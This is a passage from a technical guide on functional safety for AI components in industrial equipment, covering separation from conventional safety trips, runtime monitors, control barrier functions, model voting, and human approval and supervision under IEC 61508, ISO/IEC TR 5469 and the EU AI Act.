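If IEC publishes the third edition with the 2025 wording of Part 1 before TS 22440 is ready, developers of class I software could use the new edition immediately. The linear rule in the reactor's trip would need nothing beyond that edition, whose wording would remove the doubt about whether the standard covers such a rule.

Developers of class II software would have an incomplete set of requirements. If the robot's engineers had convinced the assessor that their person detector was class II, they could follow every published requirement of IEC 61508 and still be unable to show full conformity, because the additional requirements would not exist in final form. They could use the methods in TR 5469, agree with the assessor on further evidence, and set out the argument in a safety case. This might convince the assessor that the robot is safe, but it would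 not entitle the company to claim that the detector conforms to TS 22440.

A committee draft could help the company prepare, but the requirements may still change. The company should record which version it used and plan to compare its work with the published text. Otherwise, it might discover after training that it did not keep records the final specification requires.

If IEC publishes the 2025 wording of Part 3 unchanged, developers and assessors could also disagree about whether TS 22440 is necessary. A supplier could point out that Part 3 covers class II and mentions TS 22440 only in a note, while an assessor could insist on the additional requirements in Part 1. The disagreement might last for some time, because IEC proposed keeping Part 3 unchanged until 2028. A correction from the committee would be better than leaving each assessor to choose.

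The later publication of TS 22440 could change what developers have to do even if IEC 61508 stays the same. The 2025 draft of Part 1 cites the specification without a date, and under the draft of Part 4, the latest edition of an undated reference applies. A buyer who orders a robot in early 2027 should therefore state in the contract which edition the supplier must meet, and who pays for a new assessment if the requirements change before delivery.

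## Letting AI run equipment while conventional systems keep it safe

Many owners want the benefits of AI without depending on it for protection, so they usually let it run the equipment and leave protection to a conventional system, as with the reactor's optimiser and pressure trip. Morikawa and Matsubara describe an added monitoring function as one of the most popular safety measures. Engineers can then treat the AI as not safety-related, but they must develop the monitoring function to the SIL that the AI would otherwise have needed.

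This spares the assessor most of the difficulties with trained models, because the reactor can be safe even if the optimiser is sometimes wrong. The assessor still needs evidence that the optimiser cannot disable or weaken the trip, and that it will not cause dangerous pressure rises more often than the trip can handle.

### Keeping the AI out of the safety function

Under IEC 61508, the AI must be sufficiently independent of the system that protects people from its errors. Morikawa and Matsubara explain that engineers have to look for common cause failures, in which one event disables both, and for cascading failures, in which a fault in one spreads to the other. They then have to remove the causes. For the reactor, this leads to five requirements:

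- The trip needs its own pressure sensor, logic and shut-off valve. If the control system adjusts the feed with the same valve, a valve that sticks open can both raise the pressure and defeat the trip.
- The optimiser must have no write access to the trip. It may read the trip's pressure measurement over a one-way link, but it must be unable to change the pressure limit, bypass the trip or restart the reactor after a shutdown.
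- If the optimiser shares a computer with any safety software, each needs its own partition with reserved memory, processor time and devices. Otherwise, an overloaded optimiser could delay the safety software.
- Engineers have to search for less obvious common causes, such as a shared power supply, two sensors on the same blocked pipe, or a technician who calibrates both sensors with the same faulty gauge.
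- Anyone who wants to retrain the optimiser, widen its range of targets or connect it to another valve must first check whether the hazard and risk analysis still applies.

Owners can easily neglect the last requirement because the optimiser officially has no safety role. In the 2024 talk by Myklebust and colleagues, the doctoral researcher Niclas Flehmig proposed building change control into the design, with a separate component that retrains and rechecks the model offline under the control of a supervisor.

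*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) gives an example of what counts as protection under this approach. A panel tested a Pepper robot intended for a public library. Its camera detected most obstacles but was not safety-rated, so the panel did not count its collision avoidance as certified protection, and the robot's bumpers became critical. The robot's target speed in autonomous mode was 0.3 m/s. Under remote control by a person, it moved faster and hit obstacles with more force than the panel considered acceptable, so a speed limit in the autonomous software alone would not have been enough.

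A small robot may have only one set of motors, so its safety software has to control every command that reaches them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a wheeled rover built this way. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software that runs several operating systems on one computer, divides the rover's computer into a safety partition and an AI partition. Only the safety partition can read the laser scanner and command the motors. It writes the measured distances to a buffer that the AI partition can read but not change. A neural network in the AI partition writes speed commands to a second buffer, which the safety partition can only read. The safety partition then passes on, limits or replaces each command.

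The separation added almost no delay. More than 99% of test messages made the round trip between the partitions in 10 microseconds or less, while the rover's control cycle lasts 100 milliseconds. But partitioning cannot prevent every common cause failure, because the two partitions share a chip and the same laser scanner supplies both the network and the safety software. If the beam passes through a glass door, the network may drive the rover towards the door while the safety software detects no obstacle.

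### Why "noncritical" has to be proved

Even a perfectly separated optimiser can make the trip inadequate by causing more demands. At 0.1 demands a year, a SIL 2 trip is enough to keep ruptures to the tolerable 0.0005 a year. If the optimiser raises the rate to 0.8 demands a year, the highest acceptable probability of failure becomes

0.0005 ÷ 0.8 = 0.000625

or one failure in 1,600 demands. The trip now needs SIL 3, although nobody has changed anything in the trip itself. Technicians could bring the hardware down to 0.000625 by testing it every 1,250 hours, or about every seven weeks. But more frequent tests do not correct mistakes in the trip's software, which its developers prepared for SIL 2.

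Even a much smaller increase would cause a problem. With yearly tests, the trip's probability of failure is 0.0044, so it can handle 0.0005 ÷ 0.0044, or about 0.114 demands a year. Other causes already account for 0.1, which leaves the optimiser about one demand in 73 years. The owner could not prove such a low rate by observation, because that would take about 220 years without a demand from the optimiser. The claim would also be self-defeating, because one dangerous error in 73 years is less than one per 100,000 hours, and Fowler explains that anyone who claims such a low rate for a control system must develop it as safety-related.

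The owner can do better by having technicians test the trip twice a year. Its probability of failure then falls to 0.0022, and the optimiser can be allowed to cause up to one demand in about eight years. If the optimiser would cause 0.7 demands a year by itself, a conventional limiter on its temperature targets would have to prevent at least 82% of them. That is less risk reduction than SIL 1 requires, though engineers would still need solid evidence that the limiter works. With yearly tests, the limiter would have to prevent all but one in 51 demands, which would make it a SIL 1 safety function itself.

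The owner should also count demands after the optimiser enters service. If the true rate were at the new limit of 0.227 a year, the probability of two or more demands in one year would be only about 2%, so two in a year would be a good reason to switch the optimiser off and investigate.

Engineers should check how fast the pressure can rise as well as the number of demands on the trip. An optimiser may find a profitable way to run the reactor in which any pressure rise is faster than before. The trip's valve could then close too late to prevent a rupture.

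ISO/IEC notes that AI at usage level C can also lower the demand rate, and an optimiser that keeps the temperature steadier may well do so. But the owner should not test the trip less often just because they hope for fewer demands on it.

### A monitor that switches to a backup

Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes three designs that engineers can build around an AI component, separately or together. In one, which control engineers call the Simplex architecture, a monitor checks the AI and switches to a simple backup when it detects a possible danger. The backup may be another controller or just a power cut. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup does not have to do everything the AI does. For the reactor, it might be a fixed set of cautious temperature targets that reduces output but keeps the reaction under control.

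The monitor has to switch early enough for the backup to succeed. Cautious targets won't stop a reaction that is already running away. ISO/IEC therefore asks engineers to ensure that the system can still reach a safe state from the point where the monitor switches.

Nesti and colleagues demonstrated this with a pendulum that stands upright on the end of a rotating arm and falls over without constant correction. A neural network with 769 parameters normally balances it, and a conventional controller serves as the backup. The researchers first estimated the set of states from which the backup can recover. A state *x* consists of two angles and two angular speeds, and the estimated safe region is

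*x*ᵀ*Px* < 1

where *P* is a table of 16 numbers that the researchers calculated from a model of the pendulum and the backup. The result is near 0 when the pendulum is close to upright and reaches 1 at the edge of the region. The monitor calculates it every two milliseconds. At 1, the monitor switches to the backup, and it returns control to the network only when the value falls below 0.1. The gap between the two limits prevents rapid switching back and forth. The monitor also checks that the network's commands arrive on time.

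When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network moved it towards instability, and the monitor switched to the backup, which brought it back. They varied the numbers in their model by 5% and found no state on the region's edge from which the backup failed. But the monitor checks only the current state, so one bad command could take the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. The researchers acknowledge that a guarantee would require predicting the next state. They left this out because their estimate of the region was cautious and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

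A cautious estimate also restricts the AI, because the monitor takes control away in many states from which the backup could have recovered. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this restriction by calculating the region for current conditions and choosing among several backup controllers. They tested the method in simulation and on a real path-following robot. Their design kept the robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults and when they used a controller trained to imitate examples.

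Some machines have no simple backup. The warehouse robot is safe when it stands still, but a humanoid robot may fall over if it stops mid-step. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) presents a trained monitor that predicts whether a humanoid can still stop safely. At a cautious setting, it identified more than 99% of the unsafe states. The paper relates this result to SILs, but it falls far short of even SIL 1, which allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. If the robot relied on the monitor once an hour and the monitor was wrong one time in 100, it would fail about every 100 hours.

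### Speed limits for a moving robot

Another of the three designs leaves the AI in control but restricts its output. A limiter on the reactor might reject any temperature target above 180 °C. Engineers can specify and test the limiter like any other conventional software, without knowing how the optimiser chose the target.

The limits are hard to set. Suppose operators have always run the reactor at 170 °C. If engineers allow only 169 to 171 °C, the optimiser can do little harm but has little room to improve the process. ISO/IEC warns that simple limits can restrict an AI so much that it only imitates the limiter, which removes the reason for using AI. Wider limits leave more room, but engineers then have to show that the reactor is safe at every target within them.

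For moving equipment, a fixed limit is often unsuitable because the same command can be safe in one state and dangerous in another. A robot can safely drive at 2 m/s in an empty aisle but not half a metre from a person. Engineers can instead calculate a limit from the distance the robot needs to stop. With free distance *d*, speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *a*, the robot can stop in time if

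*h* = *d* − *vt* − *v*² ÷ 2*a* ≥ 0

The term *vt* is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake, and *v*² ÷ 2*a* is the braking distance. Suppose a person stands 2 m ahead, the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react, and it brakes at 2 m/s². Solving *h* = 0 gives a speed limit of about 2.46 m/s. Engineers should round this down, because at 2.5 m/s the robot would need 2.06 m to stop and would hit the person.

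A single fixed speed limit would be much lower. If people can appear half a metre ahead, the robot could never drive faster than about 1.07 m/s, even in an empty aisle. The formula lets the robot drive faster when its sensors show that the way is clear.

Engineers also have to ensure that the AI never brings the robot into a state where *h* is negative, because by then it is too late to brake. They can do this with a control barrier function, one of the methods that ISO/IEC mentions. In its usual form, the limiter accepts a command only if

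d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive number that the engineers choose. The left side is the rate at which the safety margin *h* changes. While the margin is large, the AI may let it shrink. As the margin approaches zero it has to shrink ever more slowly, and at zero it must not shrink at all.

At 2 m/s and 2 m from the person, for example, the margin is 0.6 m. If *α* is 5 per second, the AI may still accelerate slightly. If *α* is 1 per second, the limiter makes the robot brake immediately at about 1.2 m/s². A small *α* gives smooth, early braking but more delay, while a large one lets the AI act unrestricted for longer. At the limit of 2.46 m/s, the rule requires braking at 1.7 m/s², which the robot can achieve. The safety guarantee holds only if the brakes can always deliver the deceleration the rule requires.

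The guarantee depends on accurate values for the person's speed, the robot's braking and the distance between them. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the speed limit falls from 2.46 to about 1.27 m/s. If the person is standing still but the floor is wet and the robot brakes at only 1 m/s², the limit is about 1.8 m/s. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a robot arm obtains the operator's position from a camera and software that locates 18 points on the body, with a second sensor as a check. If such software does not detect the operator, there is no distance to put into the formula.

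Nesti and colleagues used a simpler version on their rover, which can reach about 3 m/s. The safety software defines three zones in front of the rover. It limits the speed to 1.5 m/s when an obstacle is in the outer zone and to 1 m/s when one is in the middle zone. When an obstacle is in the inner zone, it stops the rover, and an operator has to acknowledge the stop before the network may drive again. The researchers set the zones by experiment because the rover slid on the smooth floor. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the software triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. When they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the software limited the speed and the rover finished its course without colliding.

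These demonstrations are encouraging, but the researchers report individual runs rather than rates of missed obstacles or false stops. They also reduced the laser measurements to three distances after discarding every one above the rover's height of half a metre, so the safety software would not have detected a person leaning out of a rack. They made the zones smaller at the sides than they otherwise would have, because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide.

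A factory test in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) used similar zones around a robot's workstation. The robot stopped if something occupied more than 0.1% of the inner zone, and slowed to 70% of its normal speed if only the outer zone was occupied. It slowed or stopped repeatedly as workers came to load and unload materials. But a neural network determined whether the zones were occupied, so the protection again depended on a trained model. The paper describes the zone monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

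### Several models and a vote

In the remaining design, several models do the same job and the system combines their outputs. The robot's system might take a majority vote on whether a person is present, and the reactor's might use the median of three temperature targets.

Suppose three person detectors fail independently, and each misses one person in 1,000. If the robot stops when at least two of them detect someone, it misses about three people in a million (3 × 0.001²). If one detection is enough, it misses one in a billion (0.001³), but it also stops whenever any of the three gives a false alarm.

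The result is very different if the models share some of their errors. Suppose 5% of each model's misses are people the other two also miss, perhaps because their training images show few people on ladders. Whichever voting rule the developers choose, the robot then misses at least 50 people in a million. At SIL 2 and ten encounters an hour, it may miss no more than one in ten million, so its miss rate is at least 500 times the limit. To meet the limit, the models could share no more than one miss in 10,000. That would be hard to achieve, since even programmers working separately on conventional software made many of the same errors.

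ISO/IEC suggests making the models as different as possible, with different teams, labelling rules, training data, computers and sensors. Different sensors probably help most, because three models that receive the same dark image all lack the same information. Morikawa and Matsubara also want at least three models on independent hardware, each with its own fault detection. But apart from a method in the car standard, they know of no accepted way to lower the SIL of each model just because there are several. Developers may therefore still have to control systematic failures in every model at the original SIL, which they hoped to avoid by using several models.

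ISO/IEC allows developers to use simulation to support a claim of independence. Simulation can reveal shared errors, but if it includes no ladders, it won't reveal that all three models miss people standing on ladders.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor for a trained model needs some sign that the model may be wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of check. The first compares the operating conditions with fixed rules, for example that the warehouse lights are on and the robot is in a permitted aisle. Engineers can verify these rules as they would conventional software. The second checks whether an image resembles the training data. The third examines the model's internals and output for patterns that differ from those of correct detections.

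Dario and colleagues illustrate the checks with a model that detects runways for landing aircraft. Their monitor for unfamiliar images measures brightness, colour saturation, visible edges and the variety of pixel values. It rejects an image if any of these is at the extremes of the range in the training images. They found that only about 64% of the 12,212 images in a published training set met their conditions for the aircraft's position and attitude. Developers should therefore check that their data match the stated operating conditions before basing a monitor on either.

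Checking each input separately can miss combinations that the training data don't cover. For example, the reactor's cooling flow and feed rate may both be within their usual ranges, while the training data contain no case of low cooling flow with high feed. ISO/IEC warns that simple limits are unlikely to reveal such gaps, especially if there are many inputs. It also cautions against relying on a model's confidence, because it is often high when the model is wrong.

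A familiar input can also cause an error. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested monitors on everyday photographs in which a standard detector finds 64.3% of the people. Three monitors designed to detect unfamiliar inputs hardly helped. In the photographs they accepted, the detector found 65.1% to 65.5% of the people, and the monitors were only slightly better than chance at identifying photographs in which the detector had missed someone.

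The researchers' own monitor, which they trained on examples of missed people and gave access to a second, more general image model, was much better. At a setting meant to produce 5% false alarms, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs the monitor accepted. In photographs with rain, snow or fog, the detection rate rose less, from 66.1% to 71.4%.

This monitor could prevent many accidents, but it could not by itself support a SIL claim for the robot. The detector still missed 15.5% of the people in photographs that the monitor accepted. At ten images a second, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean a false alarm about every two seconds. The developers could make the robot wait for several alarms in a row, but it would then react later. Because the monitor is itself a trained model, an assessor would want to know how its developers specified and tested it.

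*TRIM* (2026) shows how quickly false alarms increase when a monitor has to catch more errors. The monitor uses several successive frames to find errors in the detection of objects in three dimensions. Its best version gave the following results:

| Share of errors detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At a 99% error-detection rate, every version of the monitor had a false-alarm rate of at least 92%, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would hardly move.

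*RESCUE* (2026) calculates when stopping a robot and restarting its task after an alarm saves effort. One monitor detected 88% of failures on a set of robot tasks but had a false alarm rate of 7.25%. Stopping would have saved effort only if that rate had been about 1% or lower. The calculation includes the effort of completing tasks but not injuries, so more false stops can be justified in a safety function. Owners who lose money through false stops still have a reason to make the monitor less sensitive, so change control has to cover the sensitivity setting too.

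### When the detector misses a person

A temperature limiter can check every target the optimiser produces. Checking a person detector with a rule is harder, because the detector gives the same output when it misses someone as when the aisle is empty.

In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, Taiwo and Ekechi (2026) measured the effect using real video of pedestrians, with simulated robots standing in the scene. A robot had to signal a stop if anyone came within half a metre. The researchers compared three rules. The first used the estimated distance to each person, the second added a safety margin for uncertainty in that estimate, and the third used only the sideways distance, as if everyone were level with the robot. Under all three rules, the robot continued if the detector found nobody.

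| Rule | Street scene: danger missed | Street scene: time stopped needlessly | Hotel scene: danger missed | Hotel scene: time stopped needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated distance | 40.6% | 1.1% | 71.4% | 1.1% |
| Estimated distance with margin | 15.1% | 11.7% | 46.7% | 14.0% |
| Sideways distance only | 13.0% | 20.6% | 51.2% | 14.6% |

The sideways rule can never overestimate how far away a person is, so with perfect positions it missed no danger. It still failed with the camera because the detector found only 43% of the people in the street scene and 26% in the hotel scene. Missed detections were the largest source of missed danger. The more cautious rules helped when the detector had found someone nearby, but they can't add a safety margin to the distance of a person the detector has missed.

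These rates are probably worse than a warehouse robot's would be. The cameras looked down from a height, people appeared small, and the researchers used a general detector without training it for these views. A better detector would miss fewer people, but the rules still could not detect those it missed.

To catch such errors, the robot needs information from a source other than the detector, such as the laser scanner. If the owner relies on the scanner for this, the scanner and its conventional logic have to meet SIL 2 without the camera. The owner also has to accept the gap above the scanner's beam or cover it with another safety-rated sensor.

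## What human supervision and approval requirements contain

Clause 8.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists highly complex decisions and models that have learned new behaviours as cases where a technical monitor for an AI component may not be feasible. The alternative it gives is a person who either intervenes in critical situations or acknowledges the system's decisions. People often call both tasks "human oversight", but if the person isn't paying attention, a system that relies on intervention continues, while one that needs acknowledgement waits.

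### What happens if the person does nothing

Suppose the reactor's optimiser calculates that 172 °C would be a better temperature target than the current 170 °C. The owner can arrange the next step in three ways:

- With advice, the optimiser displays the new target and the operator enters it by hand. If the operator does nothing, the target stays at 170 °C.
- With approval, the optimiser sends the new target to the control system, which holds it until the operator accepts it. If the operator does nothing, the target again stays at 170 °C.
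- With supervision, the optimiser changes the target itself, and the operator can reverse the change or switch the optimiser off. If the operator does nothing, the target becomes 172 °C.

Advice and approval differ mainly in how much effort they require from the operator. With advice, the operator types in the target and may mistype it, but has at least looked at the number. Approval avoids typing errors but takes only a click, which is easy to give without thinking.

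If the screen has a button for the operator to approve a target, but the target takes effect after 60 seconds even without approval, the arrangement is supervision, whatever the button's label.

Human approval cannot work for the warehouse robot's braking. At 2 m/s, the robot reaches a person two metres ahead in one second, before anyone could read a message and answer it. A supervisor with a stop button would usually be too late as well.

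The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a more detailed scale, set out in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning. The scale grades AI by how much authority the person keeps, where authority means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

| Level | What the AI does | Person's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full | Sorts incoming information for the pilot |
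| 1B | Helps the person to decide | Full | Suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot confirms or changes |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the person's direction | Full | Lands the aircraft unless the pilot decides to go around |
| 2B | Takes some decisions and acts under supervision | Partial | Virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with the pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and the person can override it after an alert | Limited | Fleet of drones, where an operator can end one drone's flight |
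| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None | |

These levels do not show what happens if the person does nothing. EASA puts the automatic landing at level 2A, and the aircraft lands if the pilot does nothing. An assistant that configures the aircraft for an approach is also at level 2A, even where the pilot makes the decision and the assistant only carries it out. The radio-frequency suggestion resembles approval but is at level 1B. An owner who uses the scale for a factory should therefore write next to the level what happens if the person does nothing.

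Two of EASA's grading rules would also be useful in a factory. Applicants who are unsure of the level should assume the higher one, and the level reflects the most the AI can do. An optimiser with an automatic mode would therefore get the higher level even if operators rarely used that mode.

EASA will initially accept no machine learning in airborne equipment items at the two most critical assurance levels, A and B, even if the pilot can override every action.

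### Which texts are binding

Article 14 of the EU AI Act regulates human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page has the current text. For nuclear sites, the Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). Owners of critical infrastructure can use *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all, wrote together. Operational technology means the computers and networks that control physical equipment.

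| Text | Latest version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Consolidated text of 27 July 2026 | Law, though the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems |
| TR 5469, clause 8.2 | 2024 | Information without requirements |
| EASA's Concept Paper | Issue 02 of March 2024, with a draft Issue 03 of June 2026 | Guidance |
| Nuclear regulators' paper | September 2024 | Neither requirements nor guidance, according to its disclaimer |
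| Guidance by CISA and partners | 3 December 2025 | Advice |

Article 14 is mainly about supervision. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article requires approval only for remote biometric identifications, such as face matches. At least two competent people must separately confirm each one before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. If the optimiser counted as high-risk, its provider could therefore comply with Article 14 without an approval step, as long as operators could supervise it effectively.

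The measures must also be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the company that uses it. The law leaves a good deal to judgement and gives no figure, for example, for how much time an operator needs to make a decision.

The aviation texts are still changing. EASA's (2026) draft Issue 03 extends its guidance to level 3 AI and was open for comment until 12 August. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications in response to the AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, these prepare the industry for level 1 and level 2 AI, and a second proposal planned for 2026 would add them to the rules for each area of aviation.

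The nuclear regulators add that if one of them accepts a use of AI, the others will not necessarily accept a similar use. An operator with plants in two of the countries may therefore have to justify the same use to both regulators.

### A person who can refuse

An operator who has to justify every refusal to the production manager will soon find it easier to accept the AI's proposals. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to decide not to use it in any particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the company using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The reactor's owner should also name one person on each shift to check proposals, because two operators can each assume that the other has done it.

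The nuclear regulators note that when a machine takes part in decisions, the person may or may not be responsible for its behaviour, and that this could affect how they license reactor operators. They suggest keeping a minimum level of qualification for jobs that AI supports. Otherwise a company might gradually replace experienced operators with people who can run the plant only while the AI works.

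Even competent plant operators need new training, because AI fails differently from the equipment they know. Nuclear operators can memorise the logic circuits of a conventional system and notice when one misbehaves, but they cannot do this with a trained model whose workings nobody can follow. The regulators therefore propose training people to recognise AI failures, take control or correct the AI, and restore it afterwards. The training has to change whenever the AI does. Article 14 adds that overseers should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

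### Enough time and independent information

An approval protects people only if the operator has time to check the proposal. If a proper check takes five minutes and the optimiser proposes a new target every ten minutes, checking fills half the shift, and the operator will probably begin to skip it. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms also distract operators and can lead to further human error.

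The nuclear regulators sort uses of AI into four regions by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. Where a failure could be serious but people have time to verify the output before anyone acts on it, as when AI helps to design a safety system, the regulators want a robust verification process. Where people cannot verify the output within a reasonable time, as with AI-optimised control and protection algorithms, the regulators do not treat human supervision as a solution, so either the AI itself must function properly or a more robust system must limit the harm.

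Some AI in factories works too fast for a person to approve its actions. CISA and its partners report that some modern local controllers run small trained models, for example to balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. Human oversight is more realistic at the level of the whole site, where models recommend actions to operators.

Operators also need information that doesn't come from the AI. If a cooling-flow sensor reads too high, the optimiser may output a higher target temperature, with an explanation based on the same wrong reading. An operator who checks only that explanation will find it convincing. Article 14 requires that people can interpret the AI's output correctly, but it doesn't require a second source of information. Nuclear operators' practice of checking a doubtful reading against other instruments is a better model.

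In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states that an AI tool may not need qualification (the formal demonstration that a tool is fit for its purpose) if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, the tool should have a qualification that matches the risk. By this standard, an operator who glances at a target and clicks "accept" has not verified the output, so the tool should still be qualified.

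ISO/IEC suggests giving the person a simulator that calculates the outcome of each possible decision, and places this aid at usage level C or D. For the reactor, level C is easier to defend, because a wrong forecast could lead the operator to accept a target that later causes a demand on the pressure trip. The simulator should not depend on the same plant records as the optimiser, or it may repeat the optimiser's mistakes.

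A person who lacks information can make a safe situation dangerous. In ISO/IEC's example, an automated car drives slowly because the road has black ice. The driver doesn't see the ice, can't understand why the car is going so slowly, and takes over. ISO/IEC concludes that human oversight sometimes fails to reduce risk to a suitable level and can add risks. The display should therefore show why the AI is operating cautiously as well as what change it proposes.

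### Defaults, stop controls and manual operation

Article 14 does not specify what happens to a proposal that nobody answers, so the owner has to decide. Keeping the last approved target is a sensible default for the reactor in normal operation. But if the cooling is failing and the optimiser proposes a lower target, that default leaves the reactor too hot when no operator answers. Protection should not depend on an answer, so engineers need a conventional function to make changes that cannot wait.

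The stop control has a firmer legal basis, because Article 14 requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Without one, operators may lose minutes looking for a way to disconnect a system that is doing harm. For the robot, the safe state is standing still. The reactor needs two separate controls, one that disconnects the optimiser while production continues at cautious targets and one that shuts down the reactor. If the owner provides only the shutdown, operators may hesitate to use it because every false alarm would mean losing a batch.

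After a stop, somebody has to run the plant by hand. CISA and its partners warn that people who depend on AI can lose the skills to operate equipment safely without it, and may miss critical information when the AI misses it. Regular manual shifts can keep those skills in use, although the owner loses some of the optimiser's benefit during those shifts.

Transferring control between a person and an AI carries its own risk. The nuclear regulators want designers to decide how the person or the AI recognises that intervention is necessary, how control passes between them, and when the AI may take it back. A reactor's operator has not taken control if the optimiser raises the target again a minute after the operator lowers it.

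### Limits, records and reviews

A tired operator may accept a dangerous proposal from the AI, so a conventional limiter should block the worst proposals before they reach the operator, as the nuclear regulators suggest. The limiter works even if nobody is paying attention, and the operator then only has to choose between acceptable targets.

Records let investigators reconstruct a decision and let owners notice when operators accept everything. EASA wants data recorded for continuous safety monitoring and accident investigation. CISA and its partners note that regulators may require an audit trail of AI-driven decisions, which can be hard to produce. An entry that reads "approved, 14:03" is of little use. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, distinguishes documenting that oversight occurred from showing what it involved.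 In its example, a doctor overrides an AI recommendation, and six months later the hospital should be able to establish what the doctor saw, how confident the AI appeared to be, and which version of the model was running. The post is not an official interpretation of the law, but its test also suits the reactor.

People who approve decisions learn from experience when to trust a model, and that experience becomes less useful if the model or the plant changes. The nuclear regulators warn that earlier confirmation of a model's performance can quickly become obsolete. Owners should therefore review the approval procedure whenever they retrain the model, replace a sensor or change the process, and tell the operators what is different.

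### An approval procedure for the reactor optimiser

Suppose engineers have shown that the reactor can run safely at any target from 165 to 180 °C while cooling is normal. The pressure trip remains separate, and the optimiser cannot change it. The owner names one operator for each eight-hour shift and introduces this procedure:

1. A conventional limiter checks each proposal before the operator sees it. It rejects targets outside the range of 165 to 180 °C, changes of more than 2 °C, and proposals that come less than 30 minutes after the last one. It also rejects every proposal while technicians are testing the trip or while the cooling flow is more than 10% below normal.
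2. The screen shows the current target, the proposed target, the optimiser's reason, and the total change since the shift began. Beside them it shows pressure, temperature and cooling flow from sensors that the optimiser does not use. A simulator forecasts how the reactor would behave at the new target if one cooling pump failed.
3. The operator reads the cooling flow from the control panel, types it in, and accepts or refuses the proposal. A refusal needs no reason and nobody else's consent.
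4. If the operator doesn't answer within 15 minutes, the proposal expires and the current target stays. The proposal also expires if the pressure or the cooling flow changes by more than 5% in the meantime, because the operator would otherwise approve it for conditions that no longer exist.
5. After an acceptance, the control system moves the target by 0.5 °C a minute. The operator can cancel the change at any time, which restores the previous target.
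6. A hard-wired switch disconnects the optimiser, and the control system returns to fixed, cautious targets. The shift supervisor must establish the cause before anyone reconnects it.
7. The control system records what the screen showed, the model version, the operator's name, the answer and the time taken. It keeps refusals and expired proposals as well.

The 30-minute interval limits the time the operator spends on proposals. It allows 16 a shift, which take 80 minutes at five minutes each, or a sixth of the shift. The screen also shows the total change, because five accepted proposals of 2 °C each could raise the reactor from 170 to 180 °C in just over two hours.

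Suppose the optimiser proposes 172 °C at 14:00. Its flow sensor has drifted and reads normal. The panel, which uses a different sensor, shows flow 8% below normal. The limiter allows that shortfall, so it has let the proposal through. The operator notices the difference, refuses the proposal, and asks a technician to check the sensor. If the operator had been out of the room, the proposal would have expired at 14:15 and the reactor would have stayed at 170 °C. If the operator had accepted without looking, the reactor would have run hotter with less cooling in reserve, but the pressure trip would still have been in place.

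A drop in cooling flow needs a separate rule. If the flow falls more than 20% below normal, conventional logic cuts the feed and then lowers the temperature, without using the optimiser or waiting for approval. It cuts the feed first because unreacted feed can build up in a reactor that is too cold and may later react all at once. For the same reason, the limiter has a lower bound as well as an upper one.

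Operators run the reactor without the optimiser for one shift a week. After any retraining, sensor replacement or change of raw material, the owner returns the optimiser to advisory mode for two weeks, and engineers compare its suggestions with the operators' choices. Change control and the counting of demands on the trip continue as before.

The optimiser stays in usage level C even when an operator must approve its targets, because a bad target that the operator accepts can still cause a demand. The owner should also be careful about claiming that the operator's refusals keep the demand rate low, because the plant would then rely on the operator for protection, and IEC counts an operator's critical actions as part of the safety-related system.

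After several months of good proposals, the owner may want new targets to take effect unless the operator objects. This would change the arrangement from approval to supervision, though the screen might look almost the same. The engineers would have to repeat the hazard and risk analysis, assuming that the reactor goes to the new target whenever nobody answers.

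## How much protection a human supervisor gives

Even an operator with good information and the authority to refuse will sometimes accept a bad target from the reactor's optimiser. An owner who wants to count on human approval needs to estimate how often that happens. Process engineers have long made such estimates for a similar task, responding to an alarm, and they usually assume that the operator fails one time in ten.

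### The credit for responding to an alarm

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says that an operator in a well-designed system typically fails on one in ten demands. If the owner takes exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training, and keeps checking them, HSE accepts that the figure may fall to one in 100, but no lower. The typical operator therefore only just reaches SIL 1.

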